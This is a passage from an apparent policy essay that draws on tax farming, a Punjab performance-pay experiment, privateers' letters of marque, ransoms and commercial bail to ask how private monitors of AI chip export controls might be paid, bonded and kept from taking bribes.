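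Two other supposed advantages are less certain. A fixed rent should have protected the king from bad years, and an advance payment worked as a loan. Coşgel and Miceli object that a king with many taxes in many regions could absorb a bad year better than a single collector, who might go bankrupt. They add that farmers often paid in instalments and had to borrow the money for any advance, quite possibly from lenders the king could have used. English and French farmers could also get their rent reduced in wartime, so it was not really fixed.

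Tax farming risked extortion because the farmer kept every extra pound he collected, whether or not the taxpayer owed it. If few people bid, he could also get the lease cheaply and make a large profit. Republican Rome was auctioning tax contracts by the third century BC. Romans called the buyers *publicani*, and Latin Bibles use the same word for the tax collectors whom the Gospels pair with sinners. In England and France, the farmers also became the king's bankers, which made them hard to dismiss.

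### Why auctions gave way to a cartel of lenders

After 1600, the English and French Crowns each stopped auctioning the right to collect their main taxes and gave it to a single syndicate of financiers. This is odd, because an auction should bring in more money. Johnson and Koyama argue that kings did this because they wanted to borrow from their tax farmers, and competing farmers could not safely lend.

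To illustrate Johnson and Koyama's model with made-up figures, suppose a lease on some tax is worth £120,000 to the most efficient farmer, £100,000 to an average one, and £80,000 to the king if he collects the tax himself. If many farmers bid, the rent rises to nearly £120,000. If the only bidder is a syndicate as efficient as the average farmer, it bargains with the king and they split the £20,000 gain over direct collection equally, so he gets £90,000. A king who doesn't need loans is therefore better off holding an auction.

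Suppose the king borrows from the tax farmer halfway through the lease and promises to deduct the loan from the remaining rent. Once he has the money, he can cancel the lease and sell the remainder to someone else. If there are many bidders, the new farmer will pay almost as much, so the king loses almost nothing by defaulting. Because farmers know this, they will not lend to him.

A syndicate of all the important financiers can punish him. If he defaults, none of them will work for him again, and he must collect the tax himself for £80,000 per lease instead of £90,000. The largest loan he would find it worthwhile to repay is:

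largest loan = ¼ × (*S* − *K*) × (1 + *δ*) ÷ (1 − *δ*)

Here *S* is what the lease is worth to the syndicate, *K* is what the tax is worth to the king if he collects it himself, and *δ* is how much he values income from the next lease compared with this one. At *δ* = 0.9, the king can borrow up to £95,000, but he gives up about £30,000 of rent on every lease to be able to do so. That is a bad bargain unless he is at war and nobody else will lend to him. War also makes a king care less about the future, which lowers *δ*, and at *δ* = 0.5 he can borrow only £15,000.

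The arrangement tends to undermine itself. Without an auction to find the cheapest collector, the king has more reason to make collection cheaper for everyone by standardising taxes, weights and measures, but this also makes it easier for him to do without the syndicate. Suppose standardisation raises the value of the tax to £110,000 for the syndicate and £106,000 for the king. The king's income rises from £90,000 to £108,000, but the syndicate's profit falls from £10,000 to £2,000, and the largest safe loan at *δ* = 0.9 falls from £95,000 to £19,000.

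French history before 1661 fits the first half of this story well. Between 1614 and 1656, the farmers' loans to the Crown ranged from 50 to 130 per cent of the lease price, and the Crown often broke the leases. Johnson and Koyama say that only a third ran their full term between 1598 and 1655, while Johnson, in *The Cost of Credibility*, says that more than a third ended early. By either account, lending to the king was risky. Antoine Feydeau held two large farms and lent the king substantial sums. In 1623 the Crown threatened to default unless he accepted a worse lease. Three years later he fled the country and the king confiscated his assets.

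Louis XIV's finance minister, Colbert, then merged the farms into what became the Company of General Farms, or General Farm. Johnson (2006), in *Banking on the King*, calls the resulting rise in revenue surprising. He estimates that farm revenues rose fourfold in real terms between 1661 and 1675, though neither trade nor tax rates had grown much. The £120,000 auction price in the example assumes that the king will honour the lease. Bidders who expect him to break it will offer far less, so a cartel that can make him honour it may pay more than a competitive auction would raise.

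The Dutch Republic and Spain give the theory some further support. Both could borrow elsewhere and kept auctioning their taxes. The Dutch leased out tax collection in small districts, mostly for six months or a year, and the tax farmers' margins were probably thin.

The evidence on standardisation is weaker. Johnson and Koyama count royal orders that limited local lords' control of tolls, courts, weights and measures, and find that they increased when the Crown was merging its tax farms. But Colbert was also standardising criminal and commercial law at the time, so the second increase may owe more to his energy as a minister than to the way France collected its taxes. Jaaidane (2019) offers a rival explanation for the later move to public collection, attributing it to the costs of verifying revenue and monitoring officials.

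### How England escaped and France did not

James I borrowed much more than Elizabeth had. In 1604 his government combined the main customs duties into a Great Farm and leased it to a syndicate that could lend to him. The rent rose from £112,400 a year to £172,500 by 1638, but the Crown did not seek the highest possible rent, because it also wanted credit from the syndicate. The loans helped Charles I to rule without Parliament. Parliament retaliated in 1641 by cancelling the leases, refusing to repay the king's debts to the farmers and fining them £150,000.

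English tax farming continued after that year, which Johnson wrongly gives as its end. Charles II brought back the surviving tax farmers after 1660. The Crown cancelled the customs contract in 1671 and the excise contract in 1683, and had its own officials collect both taxes.

Johnson and Koyama argue that England could do this because its taxes and laws were already fairly uniform, so the Crown could collect the customs almost as well as the farmers. Other historians point to the cost of war with the Dutch and to a quarrel between the Lord Treasurer and the head of the syndicate. Johnson and Koyama consider the break inevitable, which seems too strong, because the king's ministers spent much of the 1670s trying to make a new deal with the farmers, and the excise farmers lent the Crown £250,000 as late as 1677. But from 1694 the new Bank of England gave the state another source of loans,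 so it had no reason to return to tax farming. According to *Optimal Rent Extraction in Pre-Industrial England and France* (2005), the profits of the farmers and other monopolists now went to the government, whose finances improved dramatically.

In France the General Farm grew into what the *Dictionnaire numérique de la Ferme générale (XVIIe-XVIIIe siècles)* calls a "state within a state", with exceptional powers of coercion. It collected 40 to 50 per cent of the monarchy's revenue. Between 1750 and 1768 it also lent the king 244 million livres, about a quarter of his long-term borrowing, and raised more money for him by selling its own short-term notes to the public.

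The company protected this position by paying the people who supervised it. Cardinal Fleury, the chief minister, received 300,000 livres, in six instalments, for every lease signed while he was in office. If a minister left before the last instalment, his successor got the rest. Each General Farmer also had to contribute more capital than he could afford, so he sold shares in his seat, often to people at court. The list of shareholders, which the minister Turgot allowed to be published in 1776, included the king, the late king's mistress Madame du Barry, and relatives of the previous finance minister.

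Bribes did not always get the farmers easy terms. In 1774 they paid the customary bribe of 300,000 livres, but the finance minister, Terray, still made them pay 20 million more a year than under the previous lease. The loans protected them better. In October 1783 a new minister, d'Ormesson, cancelled the company's lease. Holders of its notes demanded 30 million livres, the company refused to pay, and thirty of the farmers warned Louis XVI that a default would damage his own credit. Within a week the king had dismissed d'Ormesson and restored the lease.

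In 1780, Jacques Necker bought out twenty of the sixty tax farmers and gave other managers the job of collecting some of their taxes, but private agents remained in charge. Revolutionary governments abolished the farmers' company in 1790 and executed 28 tax farmers in 1794.

### What the farmers earned and what the Crown lost

White (2004), in *From privatized to government‐administered tax collection*, concludes that the General Farmers earned high returns and left the French Crown with lower revenue. Part of those returns compensated them for absorbing the risk of fluctuating collections. In an earlier version, *France's Slow Transition from Privatized to Government-Administered Tax Collection* (2001), White says the Crown kept using them because it could not adequately monitor its own employees, absorb bad years or borrow easily.

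Johnson reports that the tax farmers made profits of up to 37 per cent on their investment in some years, but the average was probably much lower. Legay's *Bénéfices (de la Ferme générale)* gives Necker's estimate that the 1774 lease made a total profit of 55.5 million livres. Over six years that is about 9 million a year, or 6 per cent of the annual rent of 152 million. The farmers' capital fund had stood at 92 million in 1768. If it was still about that size, they made some 10 per cent a year on it, which is a good return but not a scandalous one.

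The direct loss to the Crown was therefore modest. Interest on its long-term debt came to roughly 208 million livres a year when Necker took office, and the farmers' entire profit would have covered less than a twentieth of it. The Crown lost more by being unable to reform its taxes. In 1788, taxes took 7 per cent of national income in France and 12 per cent in Britain, yet France paid 7.5 per cent a year to service its debt and Britain only 3.8 per cent (Legay, Félix and White, *Retour sur les origines financières de la Révolution française*, 2009). Tax farming was only one reason for this gap; others included regional exemptions and the lack of a parliament that could vouch for the king's debts.

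French ministers tried to recover some of the profit. After Louis XV's death in 1774, the Crown took half of the first 4 million livres the farmers made above the rent, 40 per cent of the next 4 million, 30 per cent of the 4 million after that and 20 per cent of the rest, so the farmers kept a growing share of each additional livre. Necker's lease of 1780 set a minimum rent and split everything above it equally. How much the state recovers under such a contract depends on the minimum it sets, and a former employee of the company alleged that the finance minister Calonne had deliberately set it very low in the next lease.

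### Paying tax collectors by results in Punjab

*Tax Farming Redux* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2015) describes an experiment with a milder version of the same contract, run with the government of Punjab, in Pakistan, over two financial years. Punjab divides its urban property tax among 482 units called circles, each run by an inspector, a clerk and a constable. By the second year, public lotteries had assigned 218 circles to one of three kinds of performance pay. The staff kept their salaries, so unlike tax farmers they could not lose money.

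In the *Revenue* scheme, a team received a share of whatever it collected above a benchmark:

bonus = share × (revenue − benchmark), or nothing if revenue fell short

The share was 40 per cent in small circles, 30 per cent in medium ones and 20 per cent in the largest, and averaged about 30 per cent. The benchmark was the average revenue of three earlier years plus 10 per cent, later plus 20 per cent. The researchers wanted it low enough that nearly every team would earn something from each extra rupee. Many collectors at least doubled their salaries.

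The *Revenue Plus* scheme used the same formula, but added or subtracted three-quarters of base salary according to how satisfied taxpayers were and how accurately the team had assessed their buildings. An independent survey measured both. In the *Flexible Bonus* scheme, everyone provisionally received a fixed supplement. A committee of senior officials then ranked the teams on a wider set of criteria and raised or lowered the supplement accordingly.

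| Scheme | Total revenue compared with ordinary circles, second year | Government's net return on the bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 12.9 log points higher (about 14%) | 35–51% |
| Revenue Plus | 9.3 log points higher (about 10%) | 14–28% |
| Flexible Bonus | 5.6 log points higher (about 6%, not statistically significant) | a loss |

Across all three schemes, revenue was about 10 per cent (9.4 log points) higher than in ordinary circles. Revenue in the circles with schemes grew by 41 per cent over the two years, against 28 per cent in the ordinary ones. The simplest scheme raised the most money, and taxpayers there were about as satisfied as taxpayers elsewhere. Revenue Plus made taxpayers slightly happier with the tax office but raised less.

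Almost all the extra money came from a few buildings. Over the two years, the average circle with performance pay added or revalued 83 more properties than an ordinary circle. Of these, 74 were new to the tax rolls, equal to about 3 per cent of the taxable properties in a circle. Just over half of these buildings dated from before the experiment, and the collectors had probably known about them all along. The collectors also chose valuable properties. The typical revalued property in these circles had more than twice the taxable value of an ordinary property elsewhere. Khan and colleagues' surveyors measured the buildings themselves and found that the revalued ones were, on average, taxed correctly.

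Most other owners paid no more tax, but the going rate for a bribe rose by 594 rupees, or about 32 per cent, and owners reported paying bribes more often. The exact amount is uncertain because few people would talk about their own bribes, so the surveyors asked what the owner of a similar property would pay. Owners of revalued buildings did not report the same increase.

Khan and colleagues explain both results as a bargain between the property owner and the tax collector. Let *r* be the collector's share of each rupee of tax, and let *a* and *b* be the sums that would just compensate the owner and the collector for the risk or guilt of hiding a rupee. They will collude if *r* + *a* + *b* is less than 1. Suppose an owner owes 10,000 rupees, *a* and *b* are both 0.3, and the two sides bargain as equals. Without performance pay, the bribe is 5,000 rupees. If the collector stands to earn 10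 per cent of the tax, the bribe rises to 5,500, because the owner has to make up part of the collector's lost bonus. But if *a* and *b* add up to 0.95, the same 10 per cent raises the total to 1.05, so the two no longer collude and the owner gets a full tax bill.

The collectors did not report working longer hours, and harder work would not explain higher bribes. Revenue did not rise significantly for teams that received the same reports and meetings without the money.

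The experiment found little sign of the extortion for which tax farmers were notorious. The typical property was still undertaxed, and taxpayers did not appeal more often. Khan and colleagues suggest that collectors were wary of their taxpayers, who were often richer than they were and could have them transferred. They also caution that resentment might take longer than two years to appear.

### From tax collectors to monitors

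The Punjab inspectors resemble monitors of AI rules more closely than they resemble the General Farmers. A formula set the tax, and the inspectors controlled only what the government knew about each building. A monitor who inspects data centres would also know things the government didn't, and could report them or take bribes to hide them. As in Punjab, a bounty would therefore probably lead to some more reports, and violators who still bribed monitors would pay larger bribes.

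A tax farmer's lease would work badly for monitors paid from fines. A customs farmer collects duties from honest merchants, so his income does not depend on people breaking the law. A monitor who lives on fines earns less as compliance improves, and if he also owes the state a fixed rent, he must find enough violations to cover it. Bidders would struggle to estimate what such a lease was worth, because income from export penalties varies so much from year to year. A Punjab-style benchmark would fail for the same reason. It would also penalize monitors who deterred smugglers, because their collections would fall below the benchmark and they would earn nothing.

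Punjab's collectors went after valuable buildings, which suited the government because those buildings owed the most tax. Monitors would likewise go after the largest penalties they could expect the state to collect, but a poor smuggler may do more harm than a rich exporter who made a mistake. Accuracy is also harder to check than it is for property tax. A surveyor can measure a house again, and an inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but the inspector can't easily tell who is using those chips remotely.

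Khan and colleagues suggest using strong incentives for short periods, when the government most needs information. This might suit chip controls. Employees of distributors and data centres may already know about past diversions, as Punjab's collectors knew about unlisted buildings. A temporary bounty could encourage employees to report what they know without making anyone's living depend on future violations.

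Chip monitors would presumably not lend the government money, as tax farmers did for the French king, but the government could come to depend on their expertise. If only one firm knew how to track chips, an agency that dismissed it would have almost no way to track them. England could dismiss its customs farmers partly because it could do their job almost as well. A government that wants the same freedom has to keep its own inspectors, even if they cost more than the monitor. It could also follow the Dutch and grant small, short contracts, though few firms would build an expensive tracking system for a contract that might end in six months.

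## Licences and courts: letters of marque

A tax farmer could keep whatever he collected above his rent. A privateer also made his money from what he took, but he could not sell any of it until a court had ruled that he had taken it lawfully.

Privateers were private ships that governments licensed in wartime to capture enemy merchant ships for profit. The licence, known as a commission or letter of marque, dates from the twelfth century, when it allowed a merchant to recover his losses from the foreigners who had robbed him. By the War of 1812, between the United States and Britain, it allowed the capture of any enemy ship.

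### From commission to payout

The privateer *Comet* belonged to Baltimore investors who had expected the war. According to Tabarrok and Nowrasteh (2015), in *Privateers! Their History and Future*, it had a commission eleven days after Congress declared war and took its first ship on 26 July 1812. The US Navy then had eight seaworthy ships.

Congress passed *An Act concerning Letters of Marque, Prizes, and Prize Goods* that June. To get a commission under it, a ship's owners had to give the government a signed description of the ship, its weapons and its crew, with the name and address of every owner. They also had to give a bond of $5,000, or $10,000 if the ship carried more than 150 men, guaranteed by two people with no stake in the ship. The owners could forfeit the bond if the crew broke American law, a treaty or the President's instructions. The President could cancel the commission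 at any time.

A privateer captain had to keep a journal of where he went and what he captured. At every American port, he had to swear that it was true and hand it to customs officers before he could sail again. A captain who falsified his journal forfeited $1,000, half of it to whoever informed on him, so Congress was also paying a bounty for reporting violations by privateers.

In August 1812 the *Comet* met the *Hopewell*, a British ship bound for London. According to Tabarrok's *The rise, fall and rise again of privateers*, the *Hopewell* carried sugar, cotton, coffee and cocoa that its captain expected to sell for £40,000. He fought until his ship could fight no longer. Even then, the law forbade the *Comet*'s crew from "breaking bulk", or disposing of any goods before a judgment.

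A privateer put some of its own sailors on a captured ship, or prize, and sent it to a friendly port. There the privateer had to prove to a prize court that the ship belonged to the enemy. The court examined the ship's registers and cargo lists and questioned the captured sailors. If satisfied, the court "condemned" the ship, which allowed the captors to have it sold. From January 1813, *An Act in addition to the act concerning letters of marque* required a federal marshal to auction the ship within sixty days.

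Taxes, duties and auctioneers' fees usually took half of a prize's value. The owners and the crew typically split the rest equally. The *Hopewell*'s crew divided their half into 270 shares worth about $105 each. An able seaman's two shares were worth about seven months' ordinary pay, and Captain Boyle's sixteen were worth $1,686. Boyle could also award a few extra shares, for instance to the first sailor to spot a prize.

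### What restrained privateers

Merchant ships often carried false flags and papers, so a privateer could easily seize a neutral ship by mistake. Such mistakes were the most common reason for courts to reject a prize, according to Leeson and Nowrasteh in *Was Privateering Plunder Efficient?* If the mistake was honest, the privateer only had to release the ship. If it was careless, the privateer's owners could have to pay damages, and they could lose their bond and commission for deliberate or repeated seizures of neutral ships.

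The bond probably restrained owners less than the courts did. If the *Comet*'s owners received as much as its crew, they made about $57,000 in total from the *Hopewell*. An owner who could sell a neutral ship for that much would gladly have forfeited a $10,000 bond. But he could not sell the ship without a court's approval, and if he had seized it without probable cause, the court could order him to pay damages. The captain and the privateering ship were also liable, and the 1812 Act did not limit damages to the amount of the bond.

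Courts could also punish a privateer for its conduct on other occasions. In 1805 the British privateer *Minerva* captured the ship *Anna* near the mouth of the Mississippi. The judge, Sir William Scott, discovered that the *Minerva*'s crew had earlier left the prisoners from a Spanish ship on an uninhabited island, and he refused to condemn the *Anna*.

Such cases suggest that the courts could restrain privateers, but they don't show how often privateers robbed neutrals and went unpunished. According to a more general account in Mises Wire, early licence holders sometimes committed crimes, but did so less and less over several centuries, as governments began to require bonds and courts enforced the law more consistently.

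The courts had reasons to favour the captors. Tabarrok thinks wartime courts are likely to be biased towards their own side, but he finds the American ones surprisingly fair. He cites a court that rejected the first two American prizes of the war because their captains could not yet have heard that it had begun. That is slim evidence. The government also had money at stake, since import duties could take 30 to 40 per cent of a prize's value and it would presumably have collected nothing on a neutral ship that the court released.

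During the War of Independence, one person could be both judge and interested party. Benjamin Franklin, the American minister to France, commissioned three privateers because he wanted British prisoners to exchange for captured Americans. He also sat as a judge in an American prize court in Paris.

### The work that privateers left undone

Prize courts could stop privateers from taking the wrong ships, but could not make them do work that paid nothing. In *The Provision of Naval Defense in the Early American Republic*, Ross lists four jobs of a navy: helping to invade the enemy, preventing invasion, protecting the country's own trade and damaging the enemy's. Privateers did almost nothing except damage enemy trade, because captured merchant ships were their main source of income.

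Congress also tried to pay privateers for fighting. The 1812 Act offered a privateer $20 for each person aboard any armed enemy ship of equal or greater strength that it destroyed. Sinking a ship with a crew of 100 would have earned $2,000, a small fraction of what the *Hopewell* brought in. In March 1813 Congress offered half the value of any armed British vessel that a privateer destroyed. It also offered $25 for each prisoner in 1813 and $100 in 1814.

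Even a victory over a warship could be a poor investment. In February 1815 the privateer *Chasseur* attacked a schooner that looked lightly armed but was a British naval vessel that had hidden seven more gun ports. The *Chasseur* won, but it lost five men, had seven injured, and got no prize.

Paying naval crews a salary did not fully solve this problem, because they also received prize money. During the War of 1812, Lieutenant William Henry Allen of the USS *Argus* had orders to destroy enemy merchant ships, but he tried to keep some as prizes. This left him short of men and contributed to the loss of his own ship. Congress abolished prize money for the navy in 1899.

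An AI monitor paid for each diverted shipment might do similar harm. Investigators sometimes want to leave a smuggling route open until they know who runs it, but the monitor would have an incentive to report the first shipment before a competitor did.

### Ransom: settling with the target

Sending a captured ship, or prize, to port was risky. Leeson and Nowrasteh cite an estimate that fewer than a third of American prize crews reached home in the War of 1812. Many privateers therefore sold the captured ship back to its own captain on the spot, for payment later.

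Suppose a British ship and its cargo are worth $20,000. If the privateer has a one-in-three chance of getting them to port, and duties and fees take half the proceeds, it can expect about $3,300. The British owner can expect to lose at least $6,700, even if the Royal Navy recaptures the ship whenever it doesn't reach the privateer's port and returns it free of charge. Both sides therefore gain from any ransom between those two amounts. The *Comet*'s captain agreed to ransoms of $5,000 at least four times during the war.

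Such a deal also avoided a fight, and the privateer did not have to give up sailors or feed prisoners. A privateer already heading home had less reason to make one. In March 1815, when the captain of the *Ultor* heard that the war was over, he took his last prizes with him because he had to return to port anyway.

In 1711 the British privateer *Ambuscade* captured a French ship, *Le Saint Nicolas*, carrying nine thousand fish and some salt and oil. Under a ransom contract, the French captain promised to pay 11,500 livres, about £950, and had seventy days to finish his voyage. Two men stayed behind as hostages, and the French side agreed to pay three shillings and fourpence a day for their food. The contract protected the ship from other privateers on the captor's side, because their courts would not condemn it a second time.

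A privateer could not normally sue an enemy shipowner in Britain over an unpaid ransom, but the hostage held for it could. In 1696 John Munden, an English captain, promised a French privateer £170 to ransom his ship and became the hostage himself. When the owners did not pay, he brought a case against the ship from his prison in St Malo and won. Privateers could also have a debtor's ships seized in foreign ports.

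Privateers ransomed a sizeable minority of the ships they captured. They ransomed 507 of the 3,386 British merchant ships they captured between 1776 and 1783, or 15 per cent. French privateers ransomed almost 30 per cent of their captures in the War of the Spanish Succession (1701–1714).

Leeson and Nowrasteh call ransoming "more efficient plunder", since it destroyed fewer ships and lives. They acknowledge that ransoms also encouraged more attacks by making privateering more profitable, and they cannot say which effect was larger. Ransoms also concerned the privateer's government, which wanted to deprive the enemy of ships, because a ransomed ship went on carrying enemy cargo. Britain banned its merchants from paying ransoms in 1782 and its privateers from accepting them in 1793. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh say that the United States outlawed ransoms in 1813, but American privateers apparently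 went on accepting them throughout the war.

A ransom follows the same economic logic as the side payments that might tempt an AI monitor, because both parties gain at the state's expense. Unlike a bribe, a ransom was a written contract that courts recognised, at least until governments banned it. A state could likewise let monitors settle minor violations openly if an official approved the terms and took a share. A settlement over smuggled chips would be useful to the state only if it required the chips to be returned.

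### Why governments gave up privateers

The main European powers agreed to abolish privateering in the Declaration of Paris in 1856. The United States refused to join. Secretary of State William Marcy argued that the country did not want a large permanent navy and should not accept a rule that might force it to keep one. Crawford, of the US Naval History and Heritage Command, explains that the US government would give up privateers only if navies also stopped seizing private property at sea. The country commissioned no privateers after the War of 1812, but it accepted the ban only in 1961, by implication, when it joined a United Nations convention.

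According to Ross's summary, Tabarrok attributes the decline of privateering to its piece-rate system, in which workers are paid for each unit they produce. Piece rates suit work that is easy to measure, such as capturing merchant ships. To get privateers to mount a blockade or escort a convoy, a government would have to work out a new price for each task, whereas it can order a navy to do either.

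This is a good explanation of why governments needed navies, but a less convincing one of why they abolished privateers. Captured merchant ships were as easy to count in 1856 as in 1812, so a government could have kept privateers for raiding and used its navy for everything else.

Tabarrok and Nowrasteh suggest several other reasons. Governments had become better at raising taxes and could afford permanent navies. Privateers also competed with those navies for sailors, and British privateers and naval crews sometimes fought over recruits. They also point to changes in technology that made it harder to turn a merchant ship into a useful warship, but their example, the attack submarine, came too late to explain a treaty signed in 1856.

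Others objected on moral grounds, including Franklin, who wrote in 1782, despite his own involvement in privateering, that it ruined innocent traders and turned sailors into robbers. Peace societies sent Congress four petitions against it in 1819 and 1820, but the United States kept the right to commission privateers for another 140 years. The cost of navies probably mattered more than moral objections. Britain had the strongest navy, so it had little need of privateers and feared those of other countries, while the United States had a small navy and wanted to keep the option. England had similarly stopped using tax farmers once the state could collect taxes itself.

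### The return of letters of marque

Some American politicians now want to license private groups to fight cybercrime. The furthest-reaching proposal, the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (H.R. 4988), would let the President commission private groups to seize people and property abroad if he determines that the targets belong to a criminal enterprise responsible for aggression against the United States. The bill's definition of a criminal enterprise includes foreign governments. The bill requires a bond but leaves the amount to the President. It provides no prize court, no damages for wrongful seizures and no rule about who keeps the property.

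The *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* (2026), which Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett introduced in July 2026, is closer to the old system. Licence holders would post a bond and forfeit some or all of it if they broke the terms of their licence. Under the Senate bill, they would also have to keep a log of their activities and seizures for at least five years, and the President could require them to give up as much as 15 per cent of the assets they recovered. Lee's office explains in *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026) that this money would fund further bounties for licence holders. Lee describes the arrangement as "splitting the profits with the federal government".

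Much of what hackers could recover from cybercriminals belongs to the criminals' victims. The 1812 Act dealt with the same problem by returning recaptured ships to their American owners, who paid the privateer a reasonable reward. Lee's office says the bill would help return stolen assets to Americans, but does not explain in its summary how the victims and the hackers would divide them. According to the summary, licence holders would also be immune from lawsuits over the actions their letters authorise. This is a serious departure from the old rules, which made privateer owners, captains and ships liable for captures without probable cause.

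The third measure is a presidential memorandum of 12 August 2026, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*. It creates a programme in which American companies may spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups' computers. The companies sign contracts with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, and one official from each department reviews every proposed operation. A company may not act without written approval. A company that finds it has hit an American target by mistake must stop and report it immediately.

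News reports called the participants "cyber privateers", but the memorandum offers them no bounty and no share of what they seize. The contracts might provide for ordinary fees, which would work like a retainer. Companies may also sign commercial agreements with businesses and public agencies that tell them about threats. They could perhaps charge these clients, although the memorandum does not mention fees. Hardy (2026), in *Missed the Marque*, sees no apparent financial incentive and doubts that the programme will attract the people it needs. The apparent lack of an incentive is odd because the administration had promised in its March cyber strategy to create "incentives" for private companies, as Paul, Weiss note in *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage* (2026).

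| | Bond | Payment | Records | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1812 Act | $5,000 or $10,000 | Proceeds of the prize, after a court condemns it | Sworn journal, handed over at each American port | Ended with the war |
| H.R. 4988 | Amount set by the President | Not specified | None required | In a House committee since August 2025 |
| Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act | Amount agreed with the President | Recovered assets, less up to 15% | Log kept for at least five years | Sent to committees in both chambers in July 2026 |
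| August 2026 memorandum | At least $1 million, if the department requires one | Not specified | Reports to the government | In force; operating procedures due by 11 October 2026 |

Neither bill has made visible progress. BillTrack50 lists referral to the House Foreign Affairs Committee as the last action on H.R. 4988, and Hardy wrote in September that Lee's bill was "going nowhere". Congress may prefer ordinary contracts. Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put a pilot programme for Pentagon contractors into its annual defence bill.

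Hardy points out that a company forfeits its bond for "non-compliance", which the memorandum does not define. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* warns that companies could still face legal liability, and that working out whether a criminal group has ties to a foreign state can take months. The memorandum forbids operations only against groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction, and officials are to assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. CSIS overstates this exclusion when it says that the memorandum forbids operations against any state-associated group.

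### What an AI monitor's licence could borrow

A licence for AI monitors could copy several of the 1812 rules. It could require monitors to name all their owners, which would make it harder for smugglers to control one. It could also require two independent guarantors, who would have a reason to check the monitor's honesty before risking their own money. The monitor could keep a sworn record of every inspection, including those that found nothing, and the state could reward anyone who exposed a false entry.

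The bond would have to be large, or the monitor would need other assets that a court could seize. A privateer's owners could lose a ship that typically cost $25,000 to fit out, but a monitoring firm may own little besides some computers. A $1 million bond would hardly deter a monitor offered $70 million for its silence, as in the earlier example of the Malaysian reseller.

The ban on breaking bulk could become a rule that monitors may not use, sell or publish what they find before an official has ruled on it. This would bar a monitor from selling a data centre's customer list to a competitor, for example. The rule would be harder to enforce than the original because copying a file, unlike taking sugar from a ship, leaves nothing missing for a customs officer to notice.

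Most licensed privateers had another source of income. Of the 9,151 British vessels that sought commissions between 1739 and 1815, about 78 per cent were trading ships that would take a prize if they met one. Auditors or insurers who already visit data centres might similarly hold a monitor's licence as a sideline. Since they would not depend on bounties for their living, they could stay in business when compliance improved.

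Other parts of the system depended on having a prize to seize. The privateer took his payment from the captured ship, even if its owner was bankrupt or out of reach. The ship's papers and crew supplied the evidence, and its capture ended the voyage. A monitor who reports a diverted shipment usually has none of these advantages, and the chips may already be in use in China.

The closest equivalent to a prize would be a shipment of servers that local officials stop before it leaves Malaysia. A court there could order the servers sold and give the monitor a share. Foreign courts recognised a privateer's commission under the shared law of war, but no such law obliges Malaysia to recognise an American monitor's licence, so the two governments would need an agreement. When a barred company rents computing power remotely, or someone misuses an AI model, there is usually nothing to seize.

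## Bonds posted in advance: bail agents and fine-insured bounties

An American bail agent posts a bond for a stranger facing criminal charges, whereas a privateer's owners posted one for the conduct of their own crew. If the defendant misses a hearing, the agent has a few months to find him or pay the court. Bail agents therefore make the most money when their clients obey the rules, while a monitor paid per violation earns money only when someone breaks them. Some writers want to use a similar guarantee against dangerous AI development, with insurers guaranteeing payment of the fines that bounty hunters would collect.

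### How commercial bail works

Suppose a judge sets bail at $20,000. A defendant with that much cash can deposit it with the court and get it back after his trial. Most defendants don't have it, so they pay a bail agent a non-refundable fee, commonly 10 per cent (here $2,000), and the agent promises to pay the court the full $20,000 if the defendant fails to appear.

A client who disappears for good costs the agent ten times the fee. Agents say that 95 per cent of their clients must turn up in court for them to break even (Helland and Tabarrok 2004, *The Fugitive*). They therefore ask for collateral and get relatives to co-sign, because a defendant who isn't afraid of the police may still worry about his mother's reaction if she loses her house. Agents also remind clients of their court dates, and some make them check in regularly. Applicants typically have to list their employer, car, previous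 arrests and children's schools on a form, which helps the agent find them if they run.

When a client misses a hearing, the court typically gives the bail agent 90 to 180 days to bring him back before it takes the money. Most bail agents do the searching themselves. They usually hire an outside recovery agent, or bounty hunter, only if they think the client has left the state. The recovery agent receives an agreed sum for bringing the client back, often a percentage of the bond, and normally nothing if he fails. The government pays none of this. A bail agent who is about to lose $20,000 has good reason to pay a bounty hunter $2,000 or $3,000 to avoid it.

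The threat of forfeiture only works if courts collect. After speaking at a bail industry conference, Tabarrok (2003) wrote in *Bounty Hunters* that lax regulators and expensive lawyers can make writing bad bail bonds profitable. An agent who can avoid forfeiture earns fees from risky clients and has little reason to chase them.

### The power to seize a client

In *Taylor v. Taintor* (1872), the US Supreme Court described a defendant on bail as still in custody, with his guarantors as his jailers. It called their dominion "a continuance of the original imprisonment." They could seize him whenever they liked, follow him into another state, arrest him on the Sabbath and, if necessary, break into his house. The defendant in the case, on bail in Connecticut, had gone to New York, whose governor sent him to Maine to face another charge. He was in custody there when he was due in court in Connecticut.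 The Court decided that his guarantors still had to pay his bail bond.

Helland and Tabarrok describe modern bail agents as having greater powers than the police. Agents can enter a defendant's home without a warrant, use deadly force if necessary, and bring him back across state lines without extradition proceedings.

Other people in the house have not agreed to the bondsman's powers. In *Jackson v. Pantazes* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a woman to sue a bondsman for violating her constitutional rights after he and a police officer forced their way into her home to look for a man who had skipped bail. The powers also end at the U.S. border. Sidney Jaffe missed his trial in Florida, and in 1981 two bounty hunters seized him in Toronto and took him back. Canada charged them with kidnapping, and in *Kear v. Hilton* (1983) an American appeals court upheld the extradition of one of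 them. An American monitor who seized smuggled servers in Malaysia could likewise expect to be charged and extradited.

Illinois, Kentucky, Oregon and Wisconsin banned commercial bail, and Illinois then abolished all cash bail in 2023. Texas permits commercial bail, but private investigators who pursue fugitives for bail agents may not enter a home without the occupants' consent or wear badges that make them look like officials. California requires bounty hunters to tell the local police before most arrests. England and Canada make it a crime to guarantee a defendant's bail for a fee, according to a 2008 *New York Times* article that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Expand Bounty Hunting*.

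### Whether bail agents do better than the police

Helland and Tabarrok compared bail agents with the police using Justice Department records from 1988 to 1996. The records are one-month samples of felony cases from about 40 jurisdictions, chosen to represent the 75 most populous US counties. Judges released most of the defendants on their own recognizance, a promise to return. Others paid the full bail in cash, left a deposit of 10 per cent or less with the court, or used a surety bond, the only one of these forms of release that involved a bail agent.

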